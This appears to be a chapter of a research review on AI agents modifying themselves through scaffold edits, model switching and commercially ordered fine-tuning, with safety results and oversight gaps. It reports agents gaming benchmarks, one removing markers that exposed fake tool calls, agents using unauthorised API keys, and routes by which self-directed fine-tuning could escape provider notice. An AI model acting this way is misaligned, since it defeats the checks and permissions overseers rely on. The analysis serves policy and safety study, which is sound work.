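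Even coding tests can be misleading. The model that diagnosed failures for the Darwin Gödel Machine could see the benchmark's private tests, although a manual check found no sign that the edits contained memorised answers. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that the test set-ups of both this system and Hyperagents left the code's version history readable. The Hyperagents team confirmed the leak, but the models of the time may not have exploited it. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites an evaluation by Wang and colleagues that found only limited gains on held-out tasks, and warns that sharing tasks between the search and the final test inflates results. Chen, Huang and colleagues likewise measured a small gain for Meta-Harness on changing tasks.

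Good tests are also expensive. Hao and colleagues put the cost of designing one agent with an earlier method at about $500, with only 20 sample tasks.

Gains probably shrink as the obvious faults are fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with an agent that could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, and gained 30 points. The agent on TerminalBench-2 started at 69.7% and gained about seven points. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differ. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, though they expect tools, external memory and parallel work to remain useful for harder tasks.

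### Whether the gains compound

Gains compound if earlier improvements make later ones larger or faster. The best evidence for this in the Darwin Gödel Machine comes from comparing the full system with a version in which the starting agent made every edit. That version improved early and then levelled off at 39%, while the full system reached 50%. Improved agents also seemed to be better editors, since 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits. But the full system cost more than twice as much to run, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

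Hyperagents provides a more direct test. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on paper decisions and robot rewards, froze them and had them improve a task agent for a new job, grading olympiad mathematics. They measured the improvement in the test score from the initial agent $A$ to the best of the $k$ agents that a meta agent $M$ produced:

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score}(A_{\text{best}}) - \text{score}(A)$$

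After 50 rounds, the median improvement was 0.630 with the developed hyperagents and zero with the initial ones. When the researchers transferred only the meta agent, the improvement was 0.620, so nearly all of the benefit came from better editing. The initial task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of that benefit must again have come from learning to use the right one.

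The earlier improvements gave the system a head start, but the advantage mostly disappeared in a longer run. When all the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those that started with the earlier improvements reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. They used fixed tasks, a fixed scoring method and frozen models, all of which limit how far the process can go. An agent that could also replace its model would remove the last of these limits.

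### Replacing the model with one line

A scaffold has to specify which model the provider should run, usually by name in a settings file. Suppose an agent changes the line `model = "small-model"` in its settings file to `model = "large-model"`. Its next call goes to a different set of weights, but it keeps its instructions, memory and tools. The switch doesn't train or edit either model, and both remain on the provider's servers.

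In the Polyglot results above, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%. This was slightly higher than the 30.7% reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-editing.

Yin and colleagues may have seen an agent benefit in this way. Their agent had a tool for calling language models. It scored 64.2% on the school maths problems when they restricted it to GPT-3.5 and barred outside information, and 90.6% without restrictions. Access to stronger models probably explains much of the difference, but other freedoms could have contributed.

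An agent may need a better scaffold to benefit fully from a stronger model. On SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 20% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the improved scaffold, the newer model scored almost ten percentage points higher than the older one.

The agent also needs permission to edit the file, an account with access to the other model and someone to pay the higher price. Switching can't give it a skill that no available model has. But if the agent runs on a small, cheap model, switching to the best available one may improve it far more than any fine-tuning it could order.

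A ban on editing or training weights would miss this change. A rule requiring the agent to keep using the same weights would cover it, but would also stop a user from upgrading an assistant to a new model, unless the rule applied only to changes the agent initiates.

### Products whose models write their own code

In the experiments above, a program decided which edits to keep. People make that decision in an ordinary software company, though a model may write most of the code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers the company's code in general, but some of that code is presumably part of the scaffold that Claude runs in, since Claude Code is an Anthropic product.

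Whether this is self-modification depends on who initiates the change. If a programmer asks Claude to add a menu option to Claude Code, reads the result and approves it, the programmer has modified the product, using Claude as a tool. If Claude finds a weakness in the scaffold, proposes and writes a repair, and the programmer only clicks "approve", Claude has done everything that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did except run the final test. Many real changes will fall between these two cases, and the percentage of code written by Claude doesn't show how many.

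A ban on AI systems changing their own scaffolds would therefore apply to routine work at the companies that make them, including harmless bug fixes. Exempting human-reviewed changes would solve this, but the exemption's value would depend on the quality of the review. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about six new agents a day, few enough for one person to read every edit. A company with many programmers and agents produces far more edits, and Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them.

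Even a careful reader can miss what an edit does. The agent that removed the markers for tool calls replaced them with tidier logging and added the code comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know the check depended on those markers would probably have approved the edit.

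## Agents that order fine-tuning through commercial services

Companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples and gets access to a copy of a model that has been trained on them. An agent can sometimes use this to get a skill that no available model has. With a terminal and its employer's account, the agent could place the order itself and then send its future calls to the copy. Its behaviour would then come from changed weights, although it had never edited the weights it was running on.

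### One order, step by step

In this invented example of a fine-tuning order, a company runs a coding agent on Qwen3 8B, whose weights are public. The company's code is in a programming language it designed for its own use, so the model's training data didn't include the language. Notes about the grammar haven't helped much.

| Step | Who acts | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent collects 10 million tokens of past requests and the code that passed the tests | Agent | None |
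| 2. It uploads these examples and chooses a base model and settings, such as the number of passes over the data | Agent | None |
| 3. The company's account pays | Company, perhaps without noticing | None |
| 4. The service trains an adapter on the examples | Provider | The adapter's |
| 5. The service returns an identifier for Qwen3 8B with this adapter | Provider | None |
| 6. The agent tries the copy on tasks that it held back from the training data | Agent | None |
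| 7. The agent writes the identifier into its settings file | Agent | None, but the next call goes to the copy |

The adapter in step 4 adds a correction to some of the model's matrices. If $W$ is one of these matrices and $x$ is the vector it multiplies, the copy computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are long, thin matrices. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a common choice of size, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The numbers in $W$ stay as they were, and the provider can go on using them for its other customers.

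A rule against a system altering "its own weights" fits this case badly, because the provider does the training, $W$ never changes, and the weights that do change didn't exist when the agent placed its order. A court could get past the first problem by treating the order as the agent's own act, just as a homeowner who hires a builder to knock down a wall is responsible for its removal. But unlike the wall, the agent's old model still exists, and the agent can go back to it by undoing step 7.

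### What is for sale in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used the service lost access to new training on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it stopped new jobs for customers who had not called a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can order new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 retire on 14 January 2027, so a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on the last day of orders would normally be usable for about a week.

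The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. A reply in the developer forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) said in April that the public documentation didn't list the GPT-5 family among the models customers could fine-tune. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, complained that customers could use ordinary fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. By November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. An agent running on one of OpenAI's newest models probably can't order a fine-tuned copy of that model.

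In February 2026, Microsoft announced that current customers could continue to train two older OpenAI models, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, on its own platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog post).

Fine-tuning is easier to order for open models. Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how Tinker handles the hardware, the scheduling and the saved versions of the model, while the customer controls the training through short Python commands. An agent that can write Python needs no other interface. When the service opened to everyone in December 2025, it added Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and a way to send test prompts to a model during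 its training, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company's own open model, Inkling, followed in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. By November the catalogue LLM Reference listed a newer model, Inkling 2 Mini, on Tinker.

The price is unlikely to stop anyone. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists training for Qwen3 8B at $0.44 per million tokens from 17 July 2026. At that rate, one pass over the 10 million tokens in the hypothetical order would cost $4.40. Huynh, who writes for a company that sells computing power, notes that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the chips directly.

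An agent that runs on an open model can order a fine-tuned copy of that same model. An agent that runs on one of OpenAI's newest models usually has to order a tuned copy of a weaker model instead, which is worth doing only if the copy does the agent's particular job better or more cheaply.

### A model that writes its own training data

An agent also has to decide what to put in the order. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this. In their system, SEAL, a model writes a "self-edit" containing training examples and sometimes training settings. A fixed program then uses the self-edit to fine-tune the model. Like a commercial service, the program takes data and settings and produces new weights.

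In the first experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from short passages of text:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. The program trains an adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After five attempts at each passage, the program picks the list that helped most and trains the model to write more lists like it.

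Step 4 makes this more than ordinary fine-tuning. In general form, with $\theta$ for the weights, $\text{SE}$ for the self-edit and $\tau$ for the test, the update and its reward are

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, \text{SE}), \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better than } \theta \text{ on } \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The model practised on two batches of 50 passages. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly after learning one passage at a time and after learning 200 in a single run.

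| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own list, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own list, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the bare passage achieved almost nothing, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning works poorly unless the data spells out the consequences. The practice clearly helped, but it may not be essential, because GPT-4.1 wrote lists that were nearly as useful for single passages without it. An agent on a strong model could perhaps write decent training data straight away.

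An agent could also write facts like these down. Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages partly because the model understands them fully when it has them in its prompt. Their second experiment is better evidence that self-directed training can do something text can't. It used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. The model chose how to make more examples from a few (by rotating or flipping them, for instance) and picked settings such as the learning rate. With the examples only in its prompt, the model solved none of the puzzles. Training on self-edits succeeded in 20% of attempts before practice and 72.5% after it, while a recipe designed by people reached 100%.

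Those percentages come from eight test puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to choose good training settings, but not how often training would let an agent solve a problem that hadn't been selected this way.

When the SEAL model learned passages one after another, with a new weight update for each, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, although it never collapsed. Zweiger and colleagues had built in nothing to prevent this. An agent using a commercial service can easily reduce this forgetting by keeping all its examples and training each new copy from the original model on the full set. The run with 200 passages worked roughly like this and kept most of the gain.

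The other difficulty is testing whether an edit helped. Each trial edit took 30 to 45 seconds to train and score, and people had prepared questions and correct answers for every passage. A coding agent can use its project's tests instead, but an agent that drafts letters would need some other way to tell whether a new copy of the model was better.

### Agents that train other models

SEAL automates one part of the work, while *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had agents do all of it. Each agent received a small base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), a benchmark to improve on, one H100 chip (a processor widely used for AI) and ten hours, but no data or starter code. Agents could search the web and use any method, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. Four base models and seven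 benchmarks made 28 combinations.

In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma 3 4B to write Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove the benchmark's own problems and began training on 203,178 examples. The run timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, tracked down a missing file that had broken the evaluation, and used its last 48 minutes for another round with 30,000 examples. Gemma went from solving none of the sample problems to solving 37.3%. The calls to Claude cost $4.62, and renting the chip would have cost at most about $30.

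In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their makers had trained to follow instructions. Changing only the prompt produced much of the same gain. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, the average rose to 18.1%, higher than many agents achieved by training. Base models often fail because they don't give answers in the required format, and a few examples can fix that.

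By November the agents were well ahead of those prompts. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on the open model GLM-5.2. The best agent in March closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the makers' versions, and the best in November closed 72%. The table compares results by task, averaged over the four base models.

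| Task | Untrained | Examples in prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Calling functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
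| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The agents beat the makers only at calling functions, a narrow skill with clear right answers. Even that comparison favors the agents, because they trained a separate model for each test, while the makers wanted one model that could do everything. But a specialized model may be exactly what an agent needs to get better at its own job.

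TrainExplorer also shows how an agent could get better at ordering new weights by improving its scaffold. With the same GLM-5.2 model, Claude Code scored 31.7%, over seven points less than TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer's scaffold gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from and makes it change one part of the training recipe at a time, so the effect of each change is clear. Claude Code mostly refined its first idea, switching to a different training strategy in 9.5% of cases, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer.

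Some researchers are now training models specifically to do fine-tuning. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many practice tasks in which an agent must fine-tune a model. The records of these attempts then serve as training data for the agent's own model.

All the base models in PostTrainBench have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights and are far weaker than the agents that trained them. None of the agents would have gained by replacing its own model with the one it trained, except perhaps for a narrow task it had to perform cheaply and often. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether agents can train models than of whether they can improve themselves by doing so. A commercial service would make some of the work easier, since the provider runs the hardware, but the agent would still have to choose good data.

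### Doing it without being asked

In none of these experiments did a deployed agent decide on its own to commission fine-tuning for itself. A program ran the loop in SEAL, and in PostTrainBench people set the goal, supplied the chip and told the agent to train a model. The results are evidence of ability, but they do not show whether an agent would start such a project unasked.

Some agents in PostTrainBench cheated once they had a goal. Rank and colleagues caught some training on the test questions, and others downloading a finished model from its maker and submitting it as their own work. Some found keys to paid AI services and used them without authorisation to generate training data. An agent would need to do much the same to order fine-tuning that nobody had requested. It might place such an order because it was under pressure to raise a score, without any wish to change itself.

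### Whether the copy is still the agent

After the hypothetical fine-tuning order, the company would probably say it had the same agent with an upgrade. The agent keeps its name, notes and tools, and more than 99% of its model's weights are unchanged.

Suppose instead that the agent runs on a closed model that it can't fine-tune, so it orders a tuned copy of Qwen3 8B and sends all its calls there. The two models share no weights, so in Ren and colleagues' notation, the agent has replaced $\theta$ completely and kept nearly all of $\Sigma$. It is still reasonable to call this the same agent with a different model, because its instructions, memory and job continue. If the agent also gives the copy a separate scaffold and a fresh memory and then hands over the work, "successor" is a better word. If it sends the copy only occasional tasks in the company's private language, the copy is more like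 a tool.

An agent can move between these cases without ordering anything new. By changing one number in its routing rules, it might gradually increase the share of its calls sent to the copy from 5% in the first week to 100% by the end of the month, so the self-modification would have no single date.

Strictly speaking, the fine-tuned copy is a different model from the original, because both can run at once and give different answers to the same question. But the same is true of two versions of an ordinary program, and people still call them the same program.

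*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit as a procedure that specifies how a system intends to modify itself so that its future version does better at a task. The procedure could change the weights, the scaffold or the way the model runs. The hypothetical fine-tuning order fits this definition if "system" means the whole agent, because the agent's future version will use the fine-tuned copy. If "system" means only the model, as it did in the paper's experiments, it is less clear that a separate copy counts as its future version.

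Lin and colleagues set three conditions for a self-evolving agent. A signal of success must guide its changes, the changes must last beyond the session, and the agent must decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that orders fine-tuning after failing its tests, then switches to the fine-tuned copy, meets all three, because the conditions don't require the new weights to belong to the old model. Under the third condition, the same order falls outside the definition if a manager has to approve it, even if the data and resulting weights are identical. That exclusion seems right if the manager understands the order, but harder to justify if the manager sees only a $4.40 charge.

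A rule that applied only when a model trained itself would also be easy to avoid unintentionally. Zweiger and colleagues used a single model in their experiments, but they note that a teacher model could write the training data for a separate student model. Many companies would choose that arrangement anyway, since a strong model often writes better examples than a weak one.

### What the provider can see

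Fine-tuning orders are more visible to the provider than any edit to a prompt or a note, because each one arrives as a batch of examples whose stated purpose is to change a model's behaviour. The provider also has the customer's account, payment, settings and records of every earlier job, and it can test the fine-tuned model before releasing it. If the provider hosts the model, it can also monitor the customer's use and switch the model off. But the provider may not be able to predict the result by reading the examples, because training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

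The provider can't easily see who decided to place the order. The agent uses the account and access key of the company that runs it, and the request looks the same whether an employee's script or an agent sent it. Since July, for example, OpenAI's restrictions on fine-tuning have depended on whether the organisation recently used a fine-tuned model, so an agent inside an eligible company is eligible too.

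Machine-written examples don't reveal that a customer is an agent either, because human customers routinely use them. Axios reports that Thinking Machines itself used data from other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

A company that both hosts the agent's model and sells the fine-tuning has a better chance of detecting that an agent placed the order. The command that places the order is part of the model's output, so it passes through the company's servers moments before the order arrives. The company could match the command to the order if it kept records of both and looked for matches. If the agent runs on one company's model and orders from another, the host sees only a model writing a command addressed to another business, and the seller sees what looks like a normal customer.

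An agent could also rent a chip and do the training itself instead of using a fine-tuning service, as the agents in PostTrainBench effectively did. The company renting out the chip might learn only how many hours the job took. If the agent trained the open model it runs on and saved the new weights over the old ones, it would clearly violate a ban on editing its own weights, but hardly anyone would be able to notice. Ordering fine-tuning through a service leaves far better records, but the same ban might not cover it.

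The company using the agent has the most complete evidence, since it holds the agent's logs, the settings file with the new identifier and the bill, but someone has to check them. A company that spends thousands of dollars a month on AI services could easily overlook a few dollars for a training run, especially if its engineers order such runs themselves.

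## Whether the other routes carry the same risks as weight changes

A ban on self-modification is meant to stop an agent's behaviour from drifting away from what people tested and approved, and to stop its abilities from growing unnoticed. The second purpose also applies when an agent changes only its notes or its program, because those changes can improve its abilities as much as a modest training run would. Researchers have begun to measure whether they also make an agent less safe.

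### Safety before and after

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that improve themselves in ordinary ways become less safe. It examined four routes: the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the sequence of calls the program makes to the model). The last two are parts of the scaffold.

The tests of weight changes used models that had trained on data they generated themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. Every model was less safe after this self-training. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, although the data contained nothing openly harmful. After training on tasks chosen to address its own failures, an agent that operates computers stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

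The memory and workflow tests did not change the weights. Both used RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful programs. The figures are percentages of requests.

| Route | What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Attack succeeded before | Attack succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B received strategies it had distilled from three rounds of bug fixing | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
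| Workflow | A search over 20 rounds improved a program around Qwen2.5-72B for coding exercises | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

The improved workflow had the model write three answers and then choose one, much like one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's useful edits. Although this design looked harmless, the selection step favoured detailed answers, and in one case it chose working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

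Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, and the agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds bring high ratings. A related test used 40 histories that the researchers wrote by hand to contain a misleading pattern. With these histories, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time; without them, no model did so. The test shows that agents are vulnerable to such patterns, but it doesn't measure how often the patterns occur.

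The test of tools had 25 cases, each with two tasks. The first gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. There was no earlier rate to compare this with, so it is weaker evidence of decline. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time.

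These experiments used different agents and models, so comparing their results can't show which routes are more dangerous. They do show that an agent with frozen weights can become much less safe than it was when tested.

### Attacks that outlast the session

Most of those tests did not involve an attacker, but Lin and colleagues considered attacks on self-modifying systems. They divided such a system into five parts and its updates into five stages, from initial set-up to everyday use, and rated the threats in each of the 25 combinations. They found no effective defence for 17, insufficient defences for seven and partial protection for one. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements.

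Lin and colleagues give their worst risk ratings at every stage to the agent's control structure rather than its weights, because the agent can rewrite the safety checks in that structure. They also describe a ratchet in tool libraries, where an agent that finds a dangerous tool useful keeps it and builds on it.

Researchers tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source assistant designed around self-modification. All 40 persisted through the assistant's own update process, and its security scanner blocked only one. (These figures conflict by one case, since a blocked attack shouldn't persist.) An outsider who can only send an agent messages may therefore be able to change it permanently. To do the same to an agent that never modifies itself, the outsider would normally need access to the developer's files or suppliers.

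### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Fine-tuning has a risk of its own, called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the training set at 6,000 examples and reports that most of the effect disappeared in a control where the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

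Later in 2025, Afonin and colleagues produced a similar effect with examples in the prompt alone. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the medical and security examples led to misaligned answers at rates of 2% to 17%, while insecure code led to none. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with newer models and only eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports.

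| Study | Method | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning on insecure code | 6,000 | GPT-4o: 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions, 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning on insecure code | 5,400 | Present in GPT-4o, consistent in 2 of 12 open models |
| Liu and colleagues | Examples in the prompt | 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: a rise of 30 to 32 points; Grok 4.1: about 11 points for financial advice; GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5: none |

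The rates aren't directly comparable because the questions and scoring differed. But eight examples in a prompt can affect a susceptible model as much as thousands of training examples.

The effect in prompts depends heavily on how the text is presented. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the same eight answers either as earlier replies for it to continue or as documents to consult. When presented as documents, the answers led to misaligned responses to unrelated questions less than 1% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to continue in the documents' style, the rate for the financial advice rose to 68%. They also tried two attacks urging the model to continue the harmful pattern, each with the financial and the sports advice. A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in every case.

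This matters for agents with memory, because a stored record of the agent's own past actions looks much like behaviour to continue, while a list of facts is closer to a document. Shao and colleagues tried a similar remedy by telling their coding agent to treat its memories only as references. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on the same four open models. On a 0 to 100 scale of "evilness", the models' answers averaged 27.68 after fine-tuning on insecure code, 49.94 with a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and 17.46 with eight openly evil example answers in the prompt. The system prompt's higher score isn't surprising, since an instruction to be evil is far more explicit than insecure code. Fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that resembled their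 training data, while the two kinds of prompt produced no consistent pattern of this sort. A tester who has the training data therefore has some idea which questions to try, but has to rely on reading the prompt itself when theLLM has been given a harmful one.

Several researchers doubt how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is brittle and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences made 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues against measuring misalignment with a single rate, because the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and two models with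 the same rate can behave quite differently.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appears late in training. In five of the seven runs where open models became misaligned, stopping earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early because they had no access to its intermediate versions, so they trained it more slowly, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment. An agent that orders fine-tuning from a similar service would face the same restriction.

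These doubts make fine-tuning look less dangerous in general, but they don't make it easier to approve a fine-tuning order by reading its training examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned behaviour appropriate in one setting and then repeated it where it was harmful, such as in a privacy-sensitive setting.

Part of the risk probably exists before any self-modification. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a model nobody had fine-tuned gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time when researchers strengthened a pattern already present in its internal activity. If fine-tuning and prompts both work by activating such a pattern, forbidding weight changes prevents only one way of activating it.

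### A condition on everything the agent could become

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyzes mathematically when a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably. Reliable learning means that, with enough examples, the system very probably gets close to the best predictor available to it, whatever the examples are about.

The number of examples needed to learn reliably depends on how flexible the available predictors are, because a more flexible family can fit more patterns by chance. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For example, rules that cut a line at one point and call one side positive and the other negative can label two points in all four ways. They can't label three points positive, negative, positive, so their VC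 dimension is 2. Rules with up to $d$ cuts have a VC dimension of $d+1$.

A self-modifying agent has no single family, because an edit can change what it is able to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the families $H$ of all the versions that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting edits:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}} = \bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable}} H$$

They prove that learning stays reliable for every possible source of examples if and only if

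$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K$$

Capping each version separately isn't enough, because an agent that can choose among endlessly many simple versions is itself very flexible.

The condition depends on what the agent could come to compute, not where it stores the change. A new tool and a new set of weights count the same if they make the same predictors available. Retraining a network of fixed size only selects a different predictor from a family that was already available, whereas adding tools or retrieval can enlarge the family. By this standard, a ban that covers only weight changes can forbid retraining while allowing new tools or retrieval that are less contained.

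A memory with a strict length limit would meet the condition. Suppose a frozen model reads a memory of at most 10,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about $100{,}000^{10{,}000}$ possible memories, so the VC dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 166,000. An agent that keeps adding tools has no such bound.

Wang and colleagues suggest two checks on each edit. The new version must reduce the error on held-out examples by a set margin, and it must stay within a family whose flexibility was capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and each edit must lower it by at least two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten edits. The guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the checks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's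 agent did when it removed the markers that exposed fake tool calls.

The theorem assumes that examples come independently from a source that never changes, which is rarely true of a deployed agent's work. Without that condition, the guarantee no longer applies, though learning may still succeed in practice. Reliable learning can also be unsafe. For example, the customer service agent could have reliably learned that refunds bring high ratings.

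### The four routes side by side

The table compares the routes using figures from the experiments and price lists described so far. The gains come from different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| | Direct weight change | Prompts and memory | Scaffold | Ordered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | From 7.5% to 39.0% on average for small, untrained models | Usually a few points, almost ten on average with GEPA | From about seven points to 30 or more | The same training methods, but only on models the service offers |
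| Persistence | Until someone restores the old weights | Until someone deletes the text and everything the agent built on it | Until someone restores the old code | Until the agent switches back or the provider retires the model |
| Reversibility | All or nothing, from a saved copy | Line by line | Edit by edit, with a version history | Easy while the old model is available |
| Readability | None | Good, though effects are hard to predict | Good for a programmer | Good for the examples, none for the weights |
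| Speed | Under a minute to several hours | Seconds for a note, longer for a search | Minutes for an edit, two weeks for a long search | Probably similar to a direct change, plus any queue |
| Cost | About $35 for a ten-hour run | Almost nothing to write, a little at each reading | Little for one edit, $22,000 for a long search | $4.40 for 10 million tokens on a small model |
| Who can observe it | Whoever controls the machine | The operator; a hosting provider sees only the text in use | The operator; a hosting provider sees only the resulting requests | The provider and the operator |

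The case for treating text and code more leniently is that people can read and undo them. Shao and colleagues' memory experiment supports this. The "before" figure of 99.4% refusals comes from the same model without its stored strategies, so deleting them should restore that rate. They also tried to repair a model that had trained itself, but extra safety training raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights would discard everything useful the model had learned since.

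However, being able to read a change helps only if someone reads it and understands its effect. The strategies in that experiment came from fixing bugs, and a reviewer would have had little reason to expect them to make the agent write malicious programs. Notes and edits also cost so little and take so little time that an agent can make many in a day. The provider, which may know the model best and can compare many customers, sees very few of these changes. Someone also has to notice a problem before rolling back a change, and the customer service agent would have passed a safety test at round 50 but failed it at round 60.

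Ordered fine-tuning has the opposite profile, because nobody can read the new weights but the provider can test them.

The case for leniency is therefore strong when an operator keeps old versions and retests the agent regularly. The fact that a change is written in text is a weak argument on its own, because a readable change that nobody checks can lower safety just as an unreadable one can.

### Safety tools that agents write for themselves

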